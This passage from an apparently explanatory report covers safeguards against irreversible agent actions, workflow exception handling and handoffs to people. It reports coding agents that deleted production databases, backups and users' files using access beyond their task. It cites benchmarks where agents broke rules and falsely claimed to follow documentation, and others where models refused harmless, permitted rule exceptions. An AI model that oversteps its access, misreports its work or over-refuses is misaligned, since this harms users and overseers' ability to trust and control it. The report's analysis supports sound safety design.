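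Even the airline gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In one variant, Kang and colleagues allowed only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so the software blocked nearly every change. Qwen3-8B still gained 0.087, about the same as its 0.080 gain with the full search in that set of runs. Blocking changes stops a weak agent from making wrong ones, which can raise its score because the benchmark rewards a correct final database. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown POLAR to be better than simply refusing, and that reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

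POLAR can also ask the user to confirm an action instead of blocking it. Confirmation would suit a return or an exchange better, but Kang and colleagues could not report how well it worked because the surviving records were too inconsistent.

### Three deletions in 2026

The best-known failures of 2026 involved deleted data. News reports can't show how common such accidents are, but they describe which safeguards failed and which worked.

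A coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry dates the deletion to 24 April. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was supposed to be working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post that The Daily WTF quotes. The agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed data deletion. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same call deleted the volume's backups, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

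The hosting company, Railway, had safeguards that could have prevented this, but they didn't apply to the agent's deletion. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that deletions on the company's website took effect only after 48 hours. But the older API the agent called deleted data immediately. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and PocketOS ended up with one that covered the whole account.

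Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, but he does not explicitly say that the recovery used them. He also says the call made the customer's backups look unavailable, which suggests that some of them survived. Either way, PocketOS got its data back only because Railway still had data that the agent's token could not erase.

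In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes, and the developer's word is the only evidence. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives more detail. The developer had asked the agent to work in a test copy and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven tasks went well. In the last, the agent had to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows folders that were links to the originals. While clearing the old copy, the agent followed the links and deleted the original files.

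Classifying the request would not have helped much, because clearing out a test copy is normally harmless, and the software would have had to work out where each link led to spot the danger. Git could not restore the files because the agent had also deleted Git's stored copies, though it could still list thousands of file names. The missing safeguards were a backup stored elsewhere and either a fully separate test copy or write protection for the originals.

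The third case ended better. In early November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes, as Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reported. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which the agent could not access. A synchronised copy alone might not have been enough, because synchronisation usually copies deletions too.

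### Safeguards against irreversible actions

Narrow permissions would have stopped the PocketOS deletion whatever the agent decided. Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment, and a token for the staging environment would not have worked on the live database. The service has to enforce the limit, because an agent can misread or forget an instruction in its prompt, such as the September instruction to leave the originals alone.

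Running an agent in a sandbox, which restricts the files it can reach, has a similar effect. OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. According to Thibault Sottiaux, quoted in Willison (2026), this happened most often when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox. The model tried to set up a temporary folder, confused it with the user's home folder and deleted the home folder.

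Some tool makers remove the dangerous command. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) presents a version of the database toolkit Prisma that has no command for resetting a database. This protects against an agent that uses whatever command is available, but not against one that finds another way in, as the PocketOS agent did. Restricting permissions also doesn't help when the task requires the dangerous access, since an agent can't renumber the pages of a document it isn't allowed to change.

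Staging suits such tasks better. The agent prepares its changes in a separate place, and they take effect only after a check. Railway's version lists a project's changes before applying them. This follows the part of the pivot rule that still holds, because the irreversible step comes last, after a check. However, the changes must actually be kept separate until then, which they weren't in September, and whoever checks the list has to spot a harmful deletion among the ordinary changes.

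Delayed deletion gives people time to catch a mistake after the agent has made it. With a 48-hour delay, deleting a database is a compensatable step until the time runs out, when it becomes a pivot. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the delay to deletions made through its API and to the deletion of backups. Someone still has to notice the mistake within two days, which is easy with a missing database, but three missing invoices might not come to light until the end of the year. The agent must also be unable to cut the delay short, for example by emptying the recycle bin.

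Saving the earlier state before each change works for edits as well as deletions. Waghmare and Sufi require the software to confirm that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. The copy should be somewhere the agent can't write, unlike the Git data in September. Ordinary code should do the restoring, and it should first check for later edits, as in the file experiments. Leaving the repair to the agent is risky. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a developer's home folder while trying to undo an earlier error.

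Backups beyond the agent's reach are the last resort, and the Baude case is the clearest evidence for them. They protect against mistakes that nobody predicted, including faults in the other safeguards. A useful test is whether the agent could find any password or token that would let it delete both the original and the backup. Restoring from a backup still loses any data added since it was made. A rental company that backs up its database at two in the morning and loses it at five in the afternoon would lose 15 hours of reservations.

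Copies of data can't recall an email or refund a ticket. For these actions, the options are to wait, to check more carefully or to choose a version of the step that can be reversed. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes before sending it. A traveller can pay more for a refundable ticket. Suppose it costs $690 instead of $600, with a full refund if the trip falls through. If *p* is the probability of that happening, the expected cost of the refundable ticket is:

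**$690 × (1 − p)**

The other ticket costs $600 whatever happens, so the refundable one is the better buy if *p* is above about 13%. While the agent still has to find a car and check the visa rules, *p* may well be that high. Once it has done both, the cheaper ticket probably makes more sense.

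## Changing the plan when something unforeseen happens

Suppose the agency has booked the customer's hotel, and the customer's employer then bans its staff from flying with the chosen airline. The workflow has no handler for this event. Cancelling the trip would be wasteful if another airline flies the same route. Workflow researchers dealt with such unexpected exceptions by letting people change a case's process model while the case is running.

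### Changing a running case

If a workflow system doesn't allow changes, staff make them outside the system. In *Dealing with workflow change*, van der Aalst and Jablonski (2000) argue that a system people often have to bypass is more of a liability than an asset. They classify changes by cause, timing, kind of alteration and the part of the system affected. They also separate momentary changes, which affect one case or a few, from evolutionary changes, which affect all new cases. For example, a manager's objection to an airline for one trip calls for a momentary change, while a permanent ban on that airline calls for an evolutionary one.

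An evolutionary change raises the question of what to do with cases already in progress. Van der Aalst and Jablonski list five policies, the last of which is meant for momentary changes:

| Policy | What happens to a trip in progress |
|---|---|
| Forward recovery | The system aborts the case, and staff finish it outside the system |
| Backward recovery | The system undoes the completed steps and restarts the case under the new model |
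| Proceed | The trip continues under the old model, and only new trips follow the new one |
| Transfer | The trip continues under the new model |
| Detour | The trip leaves the model temporarily to deal with the problem |

("Forward recovery" has a different meaning here than in Temporal's training material, where it means continuing from the point of failure.)

Continuing under the old model is simplest, but it would put the customer on the banned airline. Transferring the trip to the new model avoids this and keeps the finished work, but can introduce new errors.

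### The dynamic change problem

Suppose the customer first chooses an itinerary. Under the old model, the manager's approval and the flight booking can then happen in either order, and the agency finally sends an invoice. The employer now wants every manager to approve a trip before the agency books the flight. The agency changes the model and tries to transfer its running trips:

| Steps completed under the old model | Position in the new model |
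|---|---|
| None | Choose an itinerary |
| Itinerary | Get approval |
| Itinerary, approval | Book the flight |
| Itinerary, flight | No matching position |
| Itinerary, approval, flight | Send the invoice |
| All four | Finished |

The fourth trip has a flight but no approval, which can't happen under the new model. If the system moves this trip to "get approval", it will book a second flight afterwards. If it moves the trip to "send the invoice", no manager will ever approve it. The system can instead wait until the manager has approved the trip under the old model, then transfer it. The opposite change, from a fixed order to a free one, doesn't cause this problem, because every position in the stricter model also exists in the looser one.

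This example has the same structure as one that van der Aalst and Jablonski use to illustrate dynamic change, their term for moving old cases to a new process model. The error is also known as the "dynamic change bug", as in van der Aalst's *Exterminating the Dynamic Change Bug*. Checking the new model alone won't reveal the error, since new trips run correctly.

In another of van der Aalst and Jablonski's examples, a company that used to send the bill before the goods reverses the order. One customer has received the bill but not the goods. If the system transfers this case to the point in the new process between sending the goods and sending the bill, the customer gets a second bill and no goods. They call this a semantic error because detecting it requires knowing what the steps mean. They contrast it with syntactic errors, such as a process that gets stuck, which software can detect without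 any information about the business.

### Checking that a changed case is still correct

*Correctness criteria for dynamic changes in workflow systems* (Rinderle, Reichert and Dadam, 2004) surveys ways of adapting running workflows and compares the criteria for doing so correctly. A central criterion is compliance. A case complies with a changed model if its completed steps could have happened in the same order under that model. The same researchers had described efficient checks for compliance a year earlier.

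The trip with a flight but no approval fails this test because the new model doesn't allow a flight booking before an approval. The customer with a bill but no goods also fails, because the new process starts with the goods. The test can catch some semantic errors like these without rules specific to bills or goods. But passing it doesn't show that the new model is good. If the new model omits the bill, a case that hasn't reached that step still passes.

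Compliance can also be too strict. Suppose the agency repeats a search until the customer is satisfied, and someone adds a price check to each round. A trip now in its third round completed two rounds without the check, so its full history doesn't fit the new model. Comparing only the current round with the new model avoids this problem.

Another approach restricts the changes. Van der Aalst and Jablonski describe four kinds of extension: adding an alternative route, inserting steps between existing ones, adding parallel steps, and adding steps that only postpone the rest, such as a loop. If designers follow the formal rules for these extensions, every running case can move to the new model at once without getting stuck, accidentally skipping a step or unnecessarily repeating one. The rules help with adding an insurance step, but not with making the order of steps stricter.

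Even a sound consistency check may get in the way during an emergency. Mourão and Antunes, in *A Collaborative Framework for Unexpected Exception Handling*, note that someone who only wants to end a case cleanly doesn't need one. They would have the system warn users about potential problems but let them go ahead, then help them bring the case back under the model. They reason that people trying to solve a problem will get around any restriction the system imposes.

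Software can also suggest the changes. In *A Framework for Semantic Recovery Strategies in Case of Process Activity Failures*, Rinderle, Bassil and Reichert consider cases where undoing the earlier work is impossible or undesirable, such as after surgery. Their method works out possible changes from the case's data, progress and goals, then checks them against constraints such as a schedule. For example, if a truck breaks down before loading, another truck can take its place. If the goods are already on board, the new plan also needs an unloading step. If a patient's blood pressure is too high for an operation, the obvious change is to skip the operation, but waiting may be enough if the records show that the patient is very nervous.

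### Learning from earlier exceptions

A workflow system can reuse its response to an unexpected exception if it stores the response and can find it again. *Facilitating Flexibility and Dynamic Exception Handling in Workflows through Worklets* (Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to do this using worklets, which are small, complete processes that each handle one task or one exception. The main process contains placeholders, and the system chooses a worklet for each one when the case reaches it. Staff can add worklets at any time without redrawing the main process.

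The system chooses among worklets with ripple-down rules, which form a tree. Each rule has a condition and a conclusion, and up to two branches, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't. The system follows the branches until they end, and uses the conclusion of the last rule whose condition held. For example, the agency might have these rules for a cancelled flight:

| Rule | Condition | Response | Next rule if true | Next rule if false |
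|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always true | Take the airline's next flight | 1 | – |
| 1 | The next flight leaves more than 12 hours later | Book with another airline | – | 2 |
| 2 | The customer is travelling in a group | Ask the airline to keep the group together | – | – |

Now a storm closes Cologne airport, and the airline cancels a customer's flight there. The next one leaves 20 hours later.

1. Rule 0 is always true, so the system goes on to rule 1.
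2. Rule 1 is true as well, and its "true" branch ends there. The system suggests another airline.
3. A travel clerk rejects this, since no airline can land in Cologne, and books a train.
4. The system retrieves the "cornerstone case" of rule 1, the case that originally led someone to write the rule. In that case, a crew shortage cancelled a flight to Vienna and the wait was 15 hours.
5. The clerk looks for the difference that matters. The destination and the length of the wait also differ, but only the closed airport explains why the old response is wrong.
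6. The system adds rule 3 to the "true" branch of rule 1: "If the airport is closed, book a train." The Cologne trip becomes its cornerstone case.

The clerk doesn't have to understand the whole tree, because the system tests rule 3 only when rule 1 is true. Rule 3 can't change the response for a group whose next flight leaves in two hours. But the system also can't apply the new lesson elsewhere. If another storm closes an airport and the airline lists a flight three hours later, the system never reaches rule 3 and suggests waiting for a flight that may not leave either.

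The method still depends on the system recognising the kind of event. Each worklet has a separate rule tree for exceptions, and the system ignores an event if no tree matches the message announcing it. The agency's tree for cancelled flights would do nothing about the employer's ban. A later chapter, *Dynamic and Context-Aware Process Adaptation* (Adams, ter Hofstede and colleagues, 2010), calls a worklet that handles exceptions an "exlet". Designers can build a new exlet from basic operations such as suspending a work item, removing a case or compensating.

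Klein and Dellarocas (2000) organised experience by type of process instead. Their knowledge base lists how each general type of process typically fails, along with ways to detect and resolve each failure. A designer who identifies the hotel booking as a purchase from an outside supplier could look up what usually goes wrong with such purchases, even if this agency has never had the problem.

Luo and colleagues (2000) used case-based reasoning, which stores past exceptions and their solutions. When a new exception occurs, the system finds the most similar one and adapts its solution. If a hotel floods, the system might find an earlier case in which the agency moved its guests after a fire at another hotel and claimed a refund. This method doesn't need a rule that matches the exception exactly, but the result depends on how the system measures similarity. A flood on the day of arrival may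 have more in common with an overbooked hotel than with a fire three months before the trip.

On a scale from expected to unexpected exceptions, Mourão and Antunes place knowledge bases and case-based reasoning close to the expected end. This is fair, because both methods apply what an organisation already knows to slightly different events.

### When a model invents the new plan

A language model can change the plan without a stored response. It can read the employer's notice about the airline, look for another flight and check whether the hotel dates still fit. It can also use general knowledge that the agency never recorded, for example that a storm affecting Cologne may stop the trains too.

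However, compliance checking compares a case's history with a changed process model, and an agent often has no such model. Its new plan may be a few sentences, or only the next tool call. Nothing then guarantees that the agent will avoid the errors that workflow researchers worked to exclude, such as booking a flight twice or skipping the approval, although it may notice them when it reads its own history. SagaLLM does check its revised itineraries, but it requires the model to write a complete plan.

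Constraint-based workflows come closer to what an agent needs. Pesic, Schonenberg and colleagues describe models that allow everything that doesn't violate a constraint. For the trip, the constraints could be that approval comes before any flight purchase, that the customer has at most one outbound flight, and that the total stays below a limit. Software can check each proposed call against the constraints and the record of earlier calls, regardless of who made the plan. It would allow a train booking that no designer had considered, and block a second outbound flight.

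*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) describes a small version of this idea called "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The developer lists the actions a task may use. The model proposes one action at a time, and a set of rules either admits it or refuses it with a reason. The loop also has a maximum number of steps. In the published example, the admission rule checks only whether the task has permission for the action, so a permitted payment could go through twice unless the developer adds a rule against it.

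Step-by-step checks also can't show that the plan can be completed. An agent could satisfy all three constraints on the trip and still buy a flight to a city with no available hotel rooms.

### When the customer changes the instructions

The customer may also change the request unexpectedly after seeing the agent's progress. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study how much of the agent's work can be kept after such a change. They classify actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible, much as Waghmare and Sufi do. They call an action idempotent only if it leaves the outside world unchanged, as searching for flights does. Creating a draft that the agent can delete is reversible.

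Zhai and colleagues argue that reversibility limits how well any agent can adapt. A better model can't unsend an email. To measure this limit, they define the reversibility ratio of a task:

**reversibility ratio = idempotent and reversible tools ÷ all available tools**

If a travel agent has three search tools, three drafting tools and two booking tools that charge for cancellation, the ratio is 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75. Zhai and colleagues infer that at least a quarter of the agent's actions will have unavoidable costs if they conflict with new instructions. That doesn't follow, because the ratio counts tools, not how often the agent uses them, and the agent may search 20 times and book once.

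The Revision Absorber method looks for the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions, and returns to the point just before it. Suppose the agent has searched for flights and hotels, drafted an itinerary, booked a flight, booked a hotel and reserved a restaurant. The customer now wants a hotel nearer the conference. The hotel booking is the earliest conflict, so the agent keeps the flight and the earlier research, cancels the hotel and the restaurant, and replans the rest.

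Zhai and colleagues prove that, given certain assumptions, returning to this point discards the least work and requires the least compensation of any return that removes the conflict. Returning to a later point would leave the conflict in place. The proof compares only points in the sequence, so it doesn't cover cancelling the hotel alone and keeping a restaurant that the customer still wants. The published algorithm also runs compensations from the earliest action to the latest, the opposite of a saga. This order could cause problems when a later booking depends on an earlier one.

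They tested the method on three tasks of 12 to 15 steps: planning an event, arranging travel, and writing and publishing a report. The agent used DeepSeek-V3, and another instance of DeepSeek's model scored the results from 1 to 5. These are the averages over 144 runs per method:

| Response to the new instructions | Quality | Wasted steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |
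| Continue with them, but undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Return to before the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 137,000 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 | 117,000 |
| Know them from the start (ideal case) | 3.79 | 0 | 77,000 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the method, with no clear difference in quality. But the method used more tokens, so saving steps did not make it cheaper to run. Its advantage over simply continuing depended on the type of change. When the customer tightened a requirement, for instance by lowering the budget, the method scored 2.72 and continuing scored 1.92. When the customer added a requirement, the scores were almost equal, at 3.60 and 3.63.

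The experiment's design explains much of the 14.6. The new instructions always arrived immediately after the first compensable or irreversible action and contradicted it, so the earliest conflict was usually the latest action, and the method had only one step to discard. Zhai and colleagues varied the timing in a separate simulation without a real language model. When the change came after all the compensable and irreversible actions, the method wasted 2.10 steps and a restart wasted 7.67, less than four times as many.

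The method would also be harder to use with real tools, because the test tools were simulated and each had a correct label for its class, which few real tools have. A single call to a language model decides whether an old action conflicts with the new instructions, so if that call misses the hotel, the agent keeps the wrong booking. Results also depended on the agent's model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the method scored 2.07, no better than ignoring the customer's change (2.08), while a full restart scored 2.48.

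### Agents that follow rules too strictly

In some unforeseen cases, the plan is fine but a rule gives a silly result. If the price limit is $600 and the only suitable flight costs $600.01, most travel clerks would probably buy it.

DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested whether models make such exceptions. They wrote ten scenarios, each with a rule and six versions of a case that breaks it to varying degrees. In one, a friend asks you to buy flour for a birthday cake and pay no more than $10, but the cheapest flour costs between $10.01 and $25. They gave the scenarios to 303 people in the United States and, in a version updated in April 2026, to 13 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

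People bent the rules when the violation was small or the reason was good:

- 92.3% would buy the flour for $10.01.
- 83.3% would drive through a red light on an empty road to help someone who had fainted.
- 72.7% would accept the return of a shirt that arrived torn, although the shop takes back only shirts in their original condition.
- 59.6% would deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside the delivery area, but only 9.4% would do so 15 miles outside it.

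The models refused almost every time, however small the violation. Ten scenarios, each in six versions, gave 60 comparisons between people and each family of models. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60, Claude in 58, Llama in 55 and Gemini in 48.

Asking the models to reason about ethics barely helped. GPT-4o's reasoning about consequences included the claim that spending an extra cent could upset the friend. Training on people's answers worked better. The average gap between GPT-4o's refusal rate and people's was 42.6 percentage points. Training on yes-or-no answers reduced it to 29.3 points, and training on only 50 answers with explanations reduced it to 15.9. The benefit carried over to scenarios outside the training data, where the gap was 23.6 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash came slightly closer to people's refusal rates when trained on yes-or-no answers alone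 than when explanations were included.

These results measure agreement with ordinary people, who aren't necessarily right. A bank may have good reasons not to lend to someone one point below its minimum credit score. The test also required a yes-or-no answer, while a real agent could message the friend about the extra cent. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

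A prompt may have some of the same effect. Khan (2025), in *From Literal to Liberal*, told GPT-4o to separate the user's underlying goal from the explicit rule, classify the rule as a hard constraint or a soft guideline, and compare the results of keeping and breaking it. The model matched Khan's preset answers in 19 of 20 scenarios, compared with 16 for a plain prompt. A difference of three scenarios is weak evidence. The one mismatch is also debatable, since the preset answer was to switch off a smoke detector for maintenance and the model refused.

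### Agents that excuse themselves from rules

An agent that may classify rules as guidelines can do so whenever a rule is inconvenient. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, created 97 office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. For example, a payment might need two signatures and have only one. The right response was to do the permitted part and report the rest as unfinished. The test covered 12 models with publicly available weights, and the table shows how often they broke the rule:

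| Where the rule appeared | Ordinary instructions | Told to keep going until finished |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 98.3% of violations in the bottom right group, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool, so ignorance does not explain the violations. In a sample of violations that occurred only when the agent had to keep going, agents most often broke the rule by using an official exception procedure in a case that didn't meet its conditions. One agent noted that the procedure was only for payments that a bank had returned, but used it for a payment that lacked a signature and reported that it had followed the documentation.

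When told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents, while gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Lee and colleagues tested no proprietary models. They also made every approver unavailable, so the results don't show how often an agent would ask for permission if it could.

Agents in other settings also read rules and then break them. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranging medical care for patients read the guidance on consent in 76% of runs but still often acted without the patient's permission. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that some models treat a rule as binding, while others weigh it against costs and deadlines. Stating a penalty can lead the second group to treat a forbidden action as an option if they accept the penalty. If the travel policy imposes a $50 charge for exceeding the hotel limit, such an agent may decide that a better hotel is worth $50.

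Differences in setup may explain why models were strict in the flour test and lax in Unfinished-Bench. The flour test put the rule next to a single question, and nothing depended on finishing a task. In Unfinished-Bench, the rule was in a document, and following it kept the agent from reaching its goal. In Lee and colleagues' own comparison, the same models broke far fewer rules when the user stated them, which supports this explanation. An agent could therefore refuse to spend a harmless extra cent when someone asks about it, but ignore a missing signature halfway through a long task.

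Making agents more cautious reduces unauthorised actions but also makes agents fail to take more of the authorised ones. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tested 16 models on purchases that people either had or had not authorised. Without instructions, the models made between 39% and 87% of the unauthorised purchases. Giving each model the person's own written policy lowered this rate by 35 percentage points on average, but the share of authorised purchases that the models failed to make rose from 15% to 36%.

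Designers can avoid part of this trade-off by writing the tolerance into the rule and letting ordinary code apply it. A travel policy could allow fares up to 2% above the limit, so a $600.01 ticket would go through and a $650 one would not. An exception procedure for returned payments could check the bank's record before releasing any money, instead of accepting the agent's reason. Rules written in advance don't help with the torn shirt if nobody at the shop considered damage in the post, so an agent unsure whether to accept the return should ask someone with the authority to decide.

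## Handing work over to a person

The person who receives such a question often has to work out what happened before answering it. A handoff, the transfer of a decision or case from an automated system to a person, can fail if the person lacks the information, time or skill to take over. Two field studies of office work, published in 1983 and 1995, describe how people rescued cases that the official procedure or the software could not handle.

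### How office workers complete a procedure

*Office Procedure as Practical Action* (Suchman, 1983) draws on conversations recorded in a large company's accounting office in the summer of 1979. The office's official procedure for paying suppliers was simple. Staff were to compare the purchase order, the receiving department's list of delivered goods and the supplier's invoice. If the prices, quantities and tax agreed, they were to pay the invoice and file the three documents together.

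A supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The purchase order was missing. All eight items had arrived, but the paid invoices showed only items 3 and 8, which seemed to leave six items unpaid. The supplier, however, said this was the last invoice. A clerk and her supervisor searched the files until the clerk noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only the second page of two. Its $117 tax was too high for the goods on that page, so the missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, which the office had already paid for. They decided to pay for items 6 and 7 and ask the supplier for the missing page.

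The procedure has no step for this search. Suchman concludes that workers produce an orderly record, sometimes by filling in documents afterwards, and that the record doesn't show how they did the work. Fikes and Henderson (1980), at the same laboratory, also argued that office procedures often require planning and problem solving.

Suchman saw two options for system designers. They can build software that carries out the official steps, which leaves people to do all the interpretation before they enter anything, or software that helps people with the search itself. She considered full automation neither possible nor desirable. A language model that could read the files might well notice the odd tax figure today, so her claim that full automation is impossible looks less secure. But someone would still have to decide whether to pay a bill on an incomplete record.

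### An order process full of exceptions

Strong and Miller (1995), in *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, studied how often such problems occurred when a large electronics manufacturer prepared customers' orders for production. They interviewed six people who knew the process well, watched the work for eight days and recorded 602 activities. They also used company records, including processing times for about 1,000 orders.

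The company handled about 100,000 orders a year, each with about 250 pieces of information. Software was supposed to do most of the work, such as assigning parts to factories and setting a date. One hundred employees, called order processors, checked the results and dealt with exceptions, which Strong and Miller defined as cases that the software could not process correctly without a person.

An exception counted as major if it affected more than 15% of orders or took more than five minutes to handle. Of the eight kinds, three affected only 1% or 2% of orders, but one affected every order, because the software chose the month of production and a person had to choose the week. Staff caught most problems, and about 92% of orders left the process without any. The other 8%, or 8,000 orders a year, had errors that were found in the factory or at the customer's site.

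Strong and Miller compared five perspectives on exceptions. Three of them concern causes and two concern solutions:

| Perspective | View of exceptions | At the company |
|---|---|---|
| Random events | They are rare and unpredictable | Exceptions were far too common for this to explain them |
| Errors | Someone made a mistake, or the software no longer fits the organisation | Software assigned parts to factories under outdated rules |
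| Political system | Departments have conflicting goals | Sales staff submitted incomplete orders to meet their targets |
| Total quality management | The company should find the causes and remove them | The company was replacing the factory-assignment software |
| Human-computer system | Some are legitimate special cases that people and software should handle together | Software that could not configure an order gave technicians the reason |

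Removing the cause works for outdated software, but not for a conflict between departments. For example, the sales contract did not let customers change an order within 30 days of delivery. Customers could refuse the goods, so the company could not enforce this rule, and staff made the changes anyway. Building the official rule into the software only made the changes harder to make, and staff had to resubmit some changed orders as new ones.

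For such exceptions, Strong and Miller concluded that a process designed for people and computers together would perform better than one moving towards full automation. Their best example was the software that configured products, which processed 98% of orders correctly. For the other 2%, it gave the technician an explanation and a way to finish the job by hand. Their conclusion is a judgement based on one company, which also paid for the research, and they didn't test a redesigned process against a fully automated one.

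### Escalation when time runs out

The simplest handover in a workflow system is to give the work item to someone else, one of the options Russell and colleagues listed. The new person receives the same task and case data but may not learn why the last person gave up, because this option only changes who does the work.

Missed deadlines are a common reason to involve another person. SAP's *Modeled Deadline Monitoring or Standard Escalation* describes a system that sends each chosen recipient a "missed deadline" work item with information about the late task. The recipient still has to work out what to do.

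Van der Aalst, Rosemann and Dumas (2007), in *Deadline-based Escalation in Process-Aware Information Systems*, wanted the software to change its own behaviour as well. They divide escalation into three steps:

1. **Detect.** The system finds cases that are late or that it expects to be late. A simple forecast adds up the average durations of the remaining steps. If approval usually takes four hours and booking takes one, a trip still awaiting approval at two o'clock will probably miss a six o'clock deadline. This forecast ignores queues, so a simulation that includes the current workload is more accurate.
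2. **Decide.** A person, a rule or a combination of the two chooses a response. A person can take account of a weather forecast or office gossip, but may be away or too busy. A rule acts at once, but only in circumstances that its author described in advance.
3. **Do.** The system switches the late task to a different mode, in which some of the usual requirements no longer apply.

The modes form a ladder. Adapted to a manager's approval of an expensive fare, their example would look like this:

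| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 0 | The customer's manager approves the fare after seeing a full cost estimate |
| 1 | The manager may approve it without the estimate |
| 2 | Any manager in the department may approve it |
| 3 | The system skips the approval |

Each level gives somebody more freedom to finish the task but weakens the check. The last level would be a poor choice for a non-refundable ticket, since a manager's delay would remove the company's only check. Van der Aalst and colleagues warn that an escalation procedure can become the most popular way of working, and they suggest requiring staff to justify skipping a step.

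The paper's main example is an Australian insurance company. In the storm season, weekly calls rise from about 9,000 at each of its two call centres to more than 20,000. Managers bring in extra staff and switch to a shorter set of questions. An experienced employee then needs 380 seconds per call instead of 550, and a temporary one needs 450. The temporary staff take the simple new claims, while the complicated follow-up calls go to experienced employees.

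### Giving a person control of the case

Escalation rules work for delays because a company can expect and prepare for them. When a problem is unforeseen, Mourão and Antunes propose that the system stop following the process model and give control to a person.

Someone first opens a record of the exception. It must include the affected cases, the kind of event, how urgent it is, and who is responsible. Everything else can wait, because the first diagnosis is often wrong. Old entries stay in the record when the diagnosis changes, so anyone who joins later can see how it developed.

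The responsible person can then bring in colleagues, have the system collect more information, and record work done outside the system, such as a phone call. *Using WfMS to support unstructured activities* lists what that person can do to the case itself, including suspending or ending it, jumping forwards or backwards, moving a task, and choosing a new path.

*Using WfMS to support unstructured activities* also describes a real exception at a port authority that rents out land. An employee, whom the chapter calls Henry, learned that a tenant had gone bankrupt. He opened a record, noted that there was no hurry and involved his supervisor. The supervisor saw that the tenant owed €50,000 and that another company wanted the space, so he brought in a colleague from the legal department. An outside expert advised giving the tenant five days to pay before suing. The colleague attached a draft letter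 to the record, and Henry took charge of the follow-up.

The system's designers ran this test on a single case with no deadline pressure. The record kept three people informed, but email might have done nearly as well. The more useful lesson for agents is that the system required little information at the start. An agent can fill in the affected bookings and the kind of event from its log, but the operator has to choose the responsible person beforehand.

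### When an agent should ask

Workflow systems hand over at points that a designer chose, but an agent has to decide for itself whether to ask. A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake is higher than the cost of the interruption:

**p × C > I**

Here *p* is the probability that the intended action is wrong, *C* is the loss from the mistake and *I* is the loss from interrupting someone.

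Suppose an agent is about to buy a $600 non-refundable ticket. The customer asked for "next Friday", and the agent estimates a 5% chance that it has picked the wrong date. The expected loss is 0.05 × $600 = $30. If a travel clerk who earns $50 an hour needs six minutes to check, the interruption costs $5, so the agent should ask. It should ask whenever the chance of a wrong date is above $5 ÷ $600, or about 0.8%. But if a wrong hotel date costs nothing to correct, asking about it wastes the clerk's time.

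Waiting also has a cost. A 25% chance that the fare will rise by $40 before the clerk replies adds $10 to *I*. The agent should still ask, since $30 is more than $15.

The weak point is *p*, because the agent has to estimate its own chance of error. If it puts the chance of a wrong date at 0.5% when the true figure is 5%, it calculates an expected loss of $3 and buys the ticket without asking. Over 100 purchases, expected losses would total $3,000, while asking every time would cost $500. An agent is most likely to be overconfident in these cases, because if it never noticed that "next Friday" could mean two dates, it has no reason to expect a mistake. The false reports of success that Advani describes suggest the same problem, since those agents were often wrong about work they had already finished.

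An error estimate that is correct on average may not help an agent decide when to ask a person unless it also distinguishes doubtful actions from safe ones. Suppose asking costs $5, five of every 100 purchases are wrong, and each mistake costs $60. If the agent gives every purchase a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is always $3, so it never asks and loses $300. If it could narrow the five mistakes down to ten suspicious purchases, it would ask about those ten, spend $50 and lose nothing to mistakes.

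Operators can estimate *p* from past results instead of relying on the agent's confidence. If 2% of earlier ticket purchases had a mistake and an interruption costs $5, asking is worthwhile whenever a mistake would cost more than $5 ÷ 0.02 = $250. Ordinary code can then require a question before every non-refundable purchase above that amount. Some of these questions will be unnecessary, but an overconfident agent can't skip the necessary ones. Asking about everything would not solve the problem. SagaLLM's perfect telecom score similarly meant little, because it had given up on nearly all of the tasks.

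### People who approve almost everything

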